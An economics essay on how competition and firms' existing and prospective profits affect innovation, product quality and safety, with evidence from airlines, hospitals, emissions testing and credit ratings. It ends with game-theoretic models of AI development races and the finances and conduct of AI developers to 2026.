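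Economists have also used Chinese imports to test how competition affects innovation. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen found that European firms more exposed to these imports produced more patents. In the United States, greater exposure went with fewer patents. Cheap imports can reduce a firm's existing profits, which gives it more reason to innovate to escape competition, but they can also reduce the expected reward for a new product and the money available to develop it.

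Studies of changes in competition policy conflict in the same way. Griffith and Van Reenen report that innovation increased substantially after the American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. But a study of American cartels found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after prosecutors stopped them. Its author thought the extra profits helped firms pay for research, as Schumpeter would have expected.

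### Inside particular industries

Studies of a single industry can separate motives that an average across industries mixes together. In a 2017 study of hard disk drives, Mitsuru Igami examined why established makers were slower than newcomers to introduce a smaller type of drive. The established firms could innovate at lower cost and had strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals. But the new drives would have taken sales from their old ones, and Igami estimated that this explained at least 57% of the difference. This is good evidence that the replacement effect matters in practice and can outweigh pre-emption.

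Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon found a different result for computer processors in 2011. They estimated that processor quality would have improved about 4% faster if Intel had not faced its rival AMD, although higher prices would have left consumers worse off. Processors last for years, so even a monopolist competes with the ones it has already sold and has to improve new ones to persuade existing owners to upgrade.

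A firm's market share and the competitiveness of its market can also have separate effects on innovation. *Competition and Innovation in Automobile Markets* followed nine carmakers selling in the United States from 1969 to 2012. A company patented more when its own market share rose, and also when the market became more competitive. Earlier British research found a similar pattern, and showed that an innovation raised a firm's stock market value by more if the firm already had a large market share. So heavy research by large firms is weak evidence that reducing competition would increase research.

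Igami's evidence on disk drive makers supports Arrow's claim that secure rents make a firm reluctant to replace its own products. Schumpeter's claim that innovators need some reward is also hard to dispute, since few firms would pay for research that rivals could copy at once. It is much less certain that innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition, and a regulator could not safely apply the 5% margin from the British data to another industry.

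The distinction between existing and prospective rents is more useful to a regulator than the inverted-U curve. Patents can promise future profits to a firm that succeeds, while competition policy limits the profits of firms that don't innovate. Griffith and Van Reenen recommend this combination, but warn against patent rules that let leading firms lock in their position. Safety work at AI developers may or may not behave like this kind of research. If it does, a secure market position would provide money for the work, but the developer would have a commercial reason to do it only if it brought in new profits or protected profits that were at risk.

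## Profits, reputation and product safety outside banking, 1981 to 2026

A firm can also lose its future profits by selling products that are worse than it promised. Customers who find out and go elsewhere punish it much as a regulator punishes the owners of a failed bank. How competition affects this discipline depends on what customers can see and what they want. English hospitals that faced more competition had fewer deaths once patients could choose between them. In New York State, garages with more competitors passed more cars that should have failed their emissions tests.

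### The price of honesty

Shoppers can't tell by looking at a bicycle helmet whether it will protect them in a crash. Suppose a good helmet costs 40 to make, and a poor one that looks the same costs 30. Under perfect competition a good helmet would sell for 40, so an honest maker would earn nothing above its costs, while a cheat would make 10 on every helmet until buyers found out. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that such firms would always cheat. Buyers would expect this and pay only 30, so nobody would make good helmets, even if many people were willing to pay for them.

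A higher price can solve the problem. Let m be the margin above the cost of a good helmet, s the amount a cheat saves by making a poor one, and i the yearly interest rate. An honest maker earns m this year and every later year, which is worth m + m/i. A cheat earns m + s this year and nothing afterwards, if every buyer hears about the poor helmets by next year. Honesty pays if

m + m/i ≥ m + s,

which works out to

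m ≥ i × s.

At an interest rate of 10%, the maker stays honest if it can expect a lasting margin of at least 1, so a good helmet has to sell for 41 or more. The value of the future margins, m/i, corresponds to a bank's franchise value. Klein and Leffler liken the premium to "protection money" that customers pay to get the quality they were promised. The premium has to be larger if a cheating maker can quickly increase sales before buyers notice.

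Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the same condition and showed how it changes when buyers take longer to discover poor quality. If they find out only after n years, the margin must be at least [(1 + i)ⁿ − 1] × s. If they have a chance d of finding out each year, the margin must be at least i × s/d.

| When buyers discover poor helmets | Margin needed | Margin needed if the law bans helmets that cost less than 36 to make |
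|---|---|---|
| After one year | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| After five years | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| One chance in ten each year | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Safety is expensive to guarantee in this way because buyers may not be able to judge it even after using the product, as Shapiro notes. A minimum standard limits how much a seller can save by cheating, so a smaller margin is enough to deter cheating. But the standard also takes cheap products away from people who would have preferred them.

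Free entry does not necessarily destroy these rents. In Shapiro's model, a new helmet maker has no reputation, so it must sell its first good helmet for 30 and lose 10. It then earns 1 a year, which is worth exactly the 10 it lost. The published version, Shapiro (1983), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treats the premium as a return on that initial loss. In Klein and Leffler's model, firms instead spend the money on advertising, shop signs and other things that lose their value if customers leave. In both models, newcomers can expect no excess profit, but an established firm still loses money if its customers leave.

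The premium works only if buyers distrust prices that seem too low. Klein and Leffler assume buyers know what a good product costs to make, so a rival that offered helmets for 40 would find no customers. Insured bank depositors have no such reason to avoid a bank that offers unusually high interest. The premium also fails if everyone knows when the firm will stop trading. The firm would cheat in its last year, so buyers would pay only for poor quality that year. It would then have nothing to protect in the year before, so it would cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

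### Airline profits and accidents

Air passengers care about safety but cannot inspect an airline's maintenance. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident records of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. It controlled for differences in flight length, experience, foreign routes and Alaskan weather, and for changes over time that affected every airline.

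A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. But when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, the effect was larger and more precise, so the association probably doesn't just reflect some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety.

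The link was strongest among the smaller airlines. A margin 10 points higher went with an estimated 18% to 24% fewer accidents at these airlines, but had no clear effect at the largest ones. Accidents are so rare that Rose could not rule out the same effect at airlines of every size. In reports of less serious hazards from 1981 to 1986, each extra point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reports at small airlines but slightly more at large ones. Airlines may not report every hazard, so the accident figures are more trustworthy.

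These results connect safety with profits, but they are weaker evidence about franchise value. A bad year leaves an airline with less money for maintenance and training, and also with less to lose, and Rose could not separate the two explanations. The results also do not show that competition made flying more dangerous. The government stopped controlling fares and routes after 1978, and Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. Federal safety rules stayed in force, and regulators may have watched the largest airlines most closely.

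BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that they were safest when their profits were either far above or far below target. This may be because managers are most tempted to save on safety when a small saving would let them meet the target. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that each loss of profit makes an airline less careful.

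### When patients can choose

England's National Health Service has tried hospital competition under two sets of rules. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, mainly on price, and the authorities had little information about the quality of care. In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage found that competition was associated with more deaths among heart-attack patients but shorter waiting times. Hospitals seem to have neglected quality of care in favour of waiting times, which buyers could measure more easily.

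In 2006 the government fixed the price of almost every treatment and required family doctors to offer patients a choice of five providers. It also gave patients more information about waiting times and quality. A hospital now earned money only by attracting patients, and it could not attract them by cutting its price.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared the changes at about 160 hospitals after the reform. Areas with more competing hospitals had higher death rates from heart attacks than other areas before the reform, and lower rates after it. Patients in areas where competition was more feasible also went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas.

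To see why fixed prices could matter, suppose a hospital earns a margin of 500 on each patient and could reduce infections by spending 40,000 a year.

| Situation | Extra patients | Margin per patient | Extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients must use their local hospital | 20 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Patients can choose, and prices are fixed | 100 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Patients can choose, but price competition cuts the margin | 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
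| Patients can choose but can't see the improvement | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The improvement pays for itself only in the second case. Competition makes patients more responsive to quality, but price competition can also reduce the profit from each extra patient. When prices are fixed above the cost of treating one more patient, only the first effect remains. The hospital then improves its care to win future rents, even if it has no existing rents to protect.

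The English evidence is good but not conclusive. People having heart attacks rarely choose their hospital, so competition can lower their death rate only if hospitals competing for other patients improve their care overall. In a review in the medical journal *BMJ*, Bevan and Skellern questioned whether the studies justified government plans to extend competition. Results are also mixed for Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, even though it pays hospitals fixed prices. According to Gaynor and colleagues, most Medicare studies found that competition improved quality, but one in the Los Angeles area found higher death rates in more competitive markets and another found no effect.

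### When customers want leniency

Drivers in New York State take their cars to private garages for a compulsory emissions test. The state fixes the price, so the garages compete on service, and most drivers want a pass. Failing a car makes its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, and the garage can also lose profitable repair work. A garage's reputation therefore depends partly on leniency, and the hope of future business gives it a reason to pass cars that should fail.

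*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, one extra rival led stations to pass about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times that effect.

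Two comparisons suggest that the extra passes were fraudulent. Nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. They also had almost no effect on pass rates for cars built from 2001 onwards, because the rules make it harder for mechanics to get those cars through by erasing the fault codes in their computers before a test.

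Stations that had opened within the past year responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones did. This fits the franchise-value hypothesis, as do the extra risks that new Texas thrifts took. But new stations also needed customers badly, and 40% of them closed within a year. Where they had no rival nearby, new stations were stricter than established ones, so having little to lose did not by itself make them lenient.

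Competition probably explains only part of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed. At that rate, many stations with no close rival must have been cheating too.

Large manufacturers may respond similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports a study that linked fiercer competition with more cheating on emissions rules by carmakers. The study measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers. As with the garages, most of the people harmed by the pollution are not the firm's customers, so they cannot punish it by going elsewhere.

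### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit ratings are a less clear-cut case, because the investors who rely on them don't pay for them. A company that borrows by selling bonds pays an agency to judge how likely it is to default. The company wants a high rating, while investors want an accurate one. The agency's reputation among investors restrains it, but a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years, so mistakes take a long time to emerge. By Shapiro's reasoning, the agency then needs a large profit margin to keep it honest.

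Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated credit rating. From 1997 to 2007, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry grew from less than a tenth to about a third. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries, since Fitch grew much faster in some than in others. Where Fitch's share rose, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

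Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safer when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Firms' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as elsewhere, which suggests that the ratings did not get worse simply because Fitch grew where defaults were harder to predict.

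Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the claim that competition inflated ratings. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For government debt from 2000 to 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also found that stricter regulation made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business.

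Competition can also make reputation more effective. Becker and Milbourn mention a 2002 model by Johannes Hörner in which the threat of losing customers may be real only if the customers can go to another firm. They also cite a study of agencies that rate insurance companies, which found that ratings improved when a second agency entered.

How rating agencies are paid may matter more than how many there are. Until the early 1970s they charged investors for ratings, but cheap photocopying let investors easily share them without paying. Stock analysts are still paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts, and those investors can soon see whether the forecasts were right. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, which found that competition had positive effects among these analysts.

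## Models of AI races, 2016 to 2026

Most formal models of AI development assume something closer to a patent race, with a large prize for whoever finishes first, than to the yearly competition for customers among garages or rating agencies. Unlike patent races, these models include a possible disaster that can ruin every competitor, not just the one that caused it. The hope of winning makes firms in these models take more risk. Their existing profits can make them more careful, but less reliably than a bank's charter does, because a disaster caused by a rival can destroy those profits too.

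### Trading safety for speed

Several later papers build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which appeared as a technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

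A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Every team gets 0 in a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

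s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them, when they mind losing more, and when capability matters less than cutting corners.

The table applies the formulas to a case where μ is 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Chance of disaster if teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
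|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does the same to stay ahead.

Adding teams can make a race safer. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

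These teams have no existing rents to lose. They have reason to be careful because a disaster would destroy the prize and any benefit they would get from a rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same set-up to firms. It suggests that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first brings only a small advantage, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy.

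### Existing and prospective rents in one model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N AI labs has an enterprise value of B if it gets through this period, and one also wins a prize of P. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all of them with nothing.

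In Li Gan's model, each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A smaller share delays the finish but gives safety research more time. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

Suppose there are three labs, B is 1 and P is 3. If the labs are level, each expects 1 plus a third of 3, or 2. Finishing a month before the others would raise a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of its expected payoff. The lab would also get its money a month sooner, which is worth another 0.25%.

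Waiting a month therefore costs the lab 2.75%. In return it removes only its own third of the danger that a month's delay by all three labs would remove. It will wait only if a delay by all three would cut cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The general formula for this hurdle is

Nr + k(N − 1)P/(P + NB),

where r is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%, and k, here 0.075, measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. A common rule that slowed every lab equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged. Labs acting together would accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard by just 0.25%.

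As in the bank example with a prize, existing and prospective rents have opposite effects. Li Gan does not work out the following cases, but they are simple arithmetic. Doubling B lowers the hurdle from about 8.3% to 5.8%, doubling P raises it to about 10.8%, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. A lab can become twice as valuable without becoming more careful, because its carefulness depends on what share of its value comes from winning.

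Tripling either amount gives cases for which the paper reports the consequences:

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs, P = 3B | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Enterprise value tripled | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize tripled | 12.0% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
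| Common rule for all three labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

This gives some support to the franchise-value hypothesis, since labs with more to lose are much safer. But no enterprise value is large enough to bring the hurdle below 0.75%, three times the figure under a common rule, because each lab still ignores the danger it creates for the other two.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Li Gan then chose k so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model's own result is how much difference a common rule would make, which depends on how dangerous full speed is. With a 25% chance of catastrophe and a new value of k to match, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7%, which is about seven times the hurdle under a common rule instead of 33 times. A common rule would then lower the chance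 of catastrophe to 3.8%. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, impatience and the danger that each lab ignores would be enough to explain the race without any prize.

More labs make each one race harder. With P still at 3B, the hurdle rises from 5.0% with two labs to 10.6% with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Li Gan calculated, up to five labs.

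One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect. If every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs race faster, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%.

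If labs published every research finding immediately, no lab could get ahead, so publication would work as well as a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Labs in this model choose one pace for the whole period, so they cannot respond to each other. They also earn nothing from customers while they work and receive B only when they finish, so even a lab with no interest in the prize has a reason to hurry. A company that already has a profitable business would lose less by waiting. Existing rents may therefore restrain a lab more than the model implies.

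### A franchise that a rival can destroy

Caution does less to protect a franchise if a rival's failure would destroy it too.

The bank in the first example, choosing between a sure 4 and an even chance of 20, was careful if its franchise value F was at least 12. Now suppose there are two such firms, and a failure at either one destroys both franchises, though a firm keeps any profit it has already made this year. If the rival gambles, a careful firm keeps its franchise only half the time. Caution then pays if

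4 + F/2 ≥ ½ × (20 + F/2),

which works out to F ≥ 24. With three reckless rivals instead of one, F would have to be at least 96.

If F is 20, each firm is careful when it expects the other to be careful, and gambles when it expects the other to gamble. Each is worth 24 if both are careful and 15 if both gamble. So firms with the same franchise can be careful or reckless, depending on what they expect each other to do.

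The threshold is higher because a firm that gambles keeps this year's profit even if its rival then ruins the industry. If the rival's failure also wiped out that profit, the threshold would fall back to 12. The labs in Li Gan's model are in that position, since a catastrophe leaves them with nothing. They race too fast because of the prize, their impatience and the danger they ignore, not because they expect their rivals to ruin them anyway.

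Firms may race to build a technology even when they expect to lose from it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Above a critical market size, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms continue. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that this is because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part.

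Suppose that AGI has a 40% chance of earning its builder 100 and a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs each of two firms 100. Building it is worth −20 on average to the builder. A firm that lets its rival build it expects −60, while a firm that races with an even chance of winning expects −40. Each firm therefore races if it expects the other to, although both would be better off if neither did. This is true even if the 100 that each firm could lose is the value of its franchise.

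Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the market is below the critical size, but more dangerous if the market is above it. Profits could therefore pay for safety in a concentrated industry but speed up the race in a crowded one. The model's result for a firm that slows down alone is more hopeful than Li Gan's. If the firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may gain.

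*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a decision about when to invest, and also finds a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms rush ahead despite expecting a loss. It argues that legal liability can still deter a developer, even if the worst outcome would leave nobody to sue, because the developer cannot know in advance how bad a failure would be. Fear of paying for a survivable accident makes it reluctant to release an untested system. This also reduces the chance of the worst outcome, because the same fault could cause either.

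### When firms hold each other back

Firms that would each slow down if their rival did may be able to do so without a government rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down together. Each firm can change its speed of AI development at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a constant speed g. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

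A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means keeping level with safety research and running no risk. If the hazard is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

| Hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
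| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is worth the danger to both when the hazard is below the lower cutoff. If a firm's rival always races, the firm gains (1 − g)α by racing too, so it will slow down only if the hazard is higher than that.

For example, suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research moves at half speed. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. At a hazard of 8% and a discount rate of 15%, each firm is worth 10 times its current yearly profit if both pace themselves and 7.7 times if both race. Both would be better off if neither raced, but they may end up racing.

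In this model, firms hold back only because they fear losing future profits, but higher profits do not make them hold back more. If both firms' profits doubled at every level of progress, the gain from racing would double too, and the cutoffs would not change. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient owners all favour pacing.

Secrecy makes it harder for firms to pace themselves, because a firm that develops AI internally for some time before anyone sees it can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the example, firms facing an 8% hazard can pace themselves if each one's progress becomes visible within about eight years, but at a 6% hazard it must become visible within about two. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track companies' unreleased models could shorten the delay.

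*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, compares competition directly with monopoly. It assumes that a firm that stops developing AI can never restart, and that the danger comes from building more advanced AI, not from using it. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, two competitors develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that keeps wrongly assuming its rival is about to stop.

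Those two limits can be the same. A competitor goes further than a monopolist only if its rival's progress increases the percentage gain in profit it gets from its own progress. Otherwise competition adds no danger, provided the firms can observe each other clearly. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or each suspects that the other will never stop, both may continue until disaster strikes. Learning somewhat faster can also backfire, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

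### Releasing a product too early or too late

Some AI disasters would not ruin the whole industry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with new AI products that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it first and perhaps release it in the next period. An unsafe product costs its maker money and forces it to withdraw, but the rival can carry on and may gain a monopoly. If both products are safe, a firm that released first keeps more than half the market.

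Suppose the whole market is worth 1 in each period, a product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe product would cost 10 if one firm served the whole market. Releasing now loses 0.1 on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10). If testing would catch every unsafe product, the two firms together would do best to wait. The table shows what they do separately if their products are fairly similar and so tend to be safe or unsafe together (a correlation of 0.5).

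| Share of the market kept by a firm that releases first | Average gain from being first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.04 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.09 | Both wait or both release now |
| 70% | 0.17 | Both release now |

A firm that releases alone expects to lose 0.10 in the first period, so it must gain at least that much from being first. If its rival releases too, they share the market and each loses only 0.05. In the middle row, each firm therefore releases only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this motive fear of missing out. The rush is more likely when the products are more alike, because there is then a greater chance that both are safe and compete later.

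Similar products can also have the opposite effect when tests are less reliable. If the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, one firm's release reveals whether the other's product is safe. Suppose the chance that they are unsafe is 15%, tests catch 71% of unsafe products, and a firm that releases first keeps 55% of the market. Each firm makes 0.10 on average if both release now and 0.05 if both wait. But a firm that releases alone loses 0.18, while its rival waits to see the result and makes 0.38. Both firms therefore wait, although each would earn more if both released now.

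Waiting is a mistake for the firms, but the public is better off if both wait when a disaster would do enough harm to other people and the second period does not matter much more than the first. Choi and colleagues calculate that making a firm liable for the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is what consumers gain for each unit of profit, would align the firms' joint interest with the public's. Each firm would still be tempted to be first. The model leaves out spending on safety, so it explains when firms release products but not how much they invest in making them safe.

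### Where the models agree and disagree

These papers are theoretical, and none tests its predictions against how AI companies have behaved. A result deserves more trust if it holds under different assumptions.

| Model | What firms choose | Who loses if one firm causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A level of safety, once | Every team |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | One pace for the whole period | Every lab |
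| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Every firm |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Speed at every moment | Both firms |
| Choi and colleagues | When to release a product | The firm that caused it, and the public |

In these models, firms take more risk when coming first matters more. This is the most robust result, and it holds whether the advantage is a prize, a larger market share or avoiding a rival's victory, and whether a disaster ruins one firm or all of them. The effect of existing rents is less certain, because only Li Gan's model separates them from the prize. In that model, existing rents make labs more careful if the rents grow faster than the prize.

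Adding competitors usually increases the danger in these models, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters much more than cutting corners. The models of pacing and of product release have only two firms, so they cannot show how a third or fourth would affect the danger.

The models differ most on whether information about rivals makes a race safer. Knowing more about rivals is harmful in *Racing to the Precipice*, while visible progress generally helps firms hold back in the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh. The results differ mainly because teams in the first model choose their safety level only once, and can use what they know about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep adjusting their speed, so they can also reward restraint and respond to a breach. Real developers are closer to these firms because they make many decisions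 over several years, but they can also hide much of their progress.

Firms that cooperated perfectly would still take more risk than the public might want. In Li Gan's main case, three labs acting together would accept a 6% chance of catastrophe, because they count only their own potential losses.

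## How AI developers acted as competition grew, 2021 to 2026

Companies that specialise in AI have little monopoly profit to protect now, but their investors expect enormous profits later. Google already had a very profitable search business when it began building chatbots. If the franchise-value hypothesis applies to AI, Google should have been more careful than its newer rivals, and developers should have become less careful as competition grew. Some of their behaviour fits these predictions, but in 2026 several developers also called for slower development. Every episode also has at least one other plausible explanation.

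### What developers earn

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in autumn 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of accounting charges linked to the company's rising valuation.

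Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money Anthropic has raised at $141 billion. If investors could earn 10% a year on it elsewhere, that adds a cost of about $3.5 billion a quarter and brings the company's economic rent in the third quarter to roughly minus $4 billion. This figure is probably too low, because most of the money was still in the bank and the accounts deduct the cost of developing future models from current sales. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable because its cash flow in the first half of the year was $3.9 billion.

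When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, they briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97. On the same share count, that price values the company at about $1.7 trillion.

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. If revenue stayed at that level forever and a quarter of it was rent, those rents would be worth about $200 billion, discounted at 10% a year. Adding the company's cash, including what it raised in the share sale, brings the total to about $410 billion, or a quarter of the market value. Investors are paying the rest for expected growth, which means prospective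 rents. Not all of those rents depend on beating rivals to a breakthrough, since a growing market could enrich several companies at once.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. As of June 2026, investors had last valued it at $852 billion (Fortune, 2026). Google and Meta have large existing rents, but these come mainly from advertising.

### How long a lead lasts

A short lead has little franchise value. At a 10% discount rate, a lead that earns a developer $1 billion a month in economic rent would be worth just under $6 billion if it lasted six months and $120 billion if it were permanent.

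So far leads have been short. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that, a year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4. The two best models were so similar that users comparing their answers preferred the leader's only about 52% of the time. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving another customer.

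The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks which models offer the best quality at each price. The number of developers at this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer's place there lasts only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Rents may not have fallen with prices, because costs have also fallen and customers now use far more AI for each task. But a company that can lose its position in months cannot count on keeping whatever rents it earns.

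The case that the market will eventually tip towards monopoly rests mainly on scale. A model costs the same to train however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million subscribers spends $100 per subscriber, while one with 10 million spends $1,000. The largest company can also learn from more users' data. Korinek and Vipra add that companies that own several stages of the supply chain may shut out rivals, and the OECD expects these risks to grow.

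AI that helps build better AI could make a lead last much longer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI this way, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

But newcomers have kept arriving. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, which limits what the others can charge. The evidence to late 2026 favours the competitive view for AI models, though not for the chips that run them. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Some of the industry's most secure monopoly profits may therefore go to Nvidia, which does not decide how carefully developers test their models.

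### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, and by 2021 the company had a capable chatbot called LaMDA. Two of LaMDA's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to release the technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had refused, at least once because it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two researchers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which let the public talk to invented characters.

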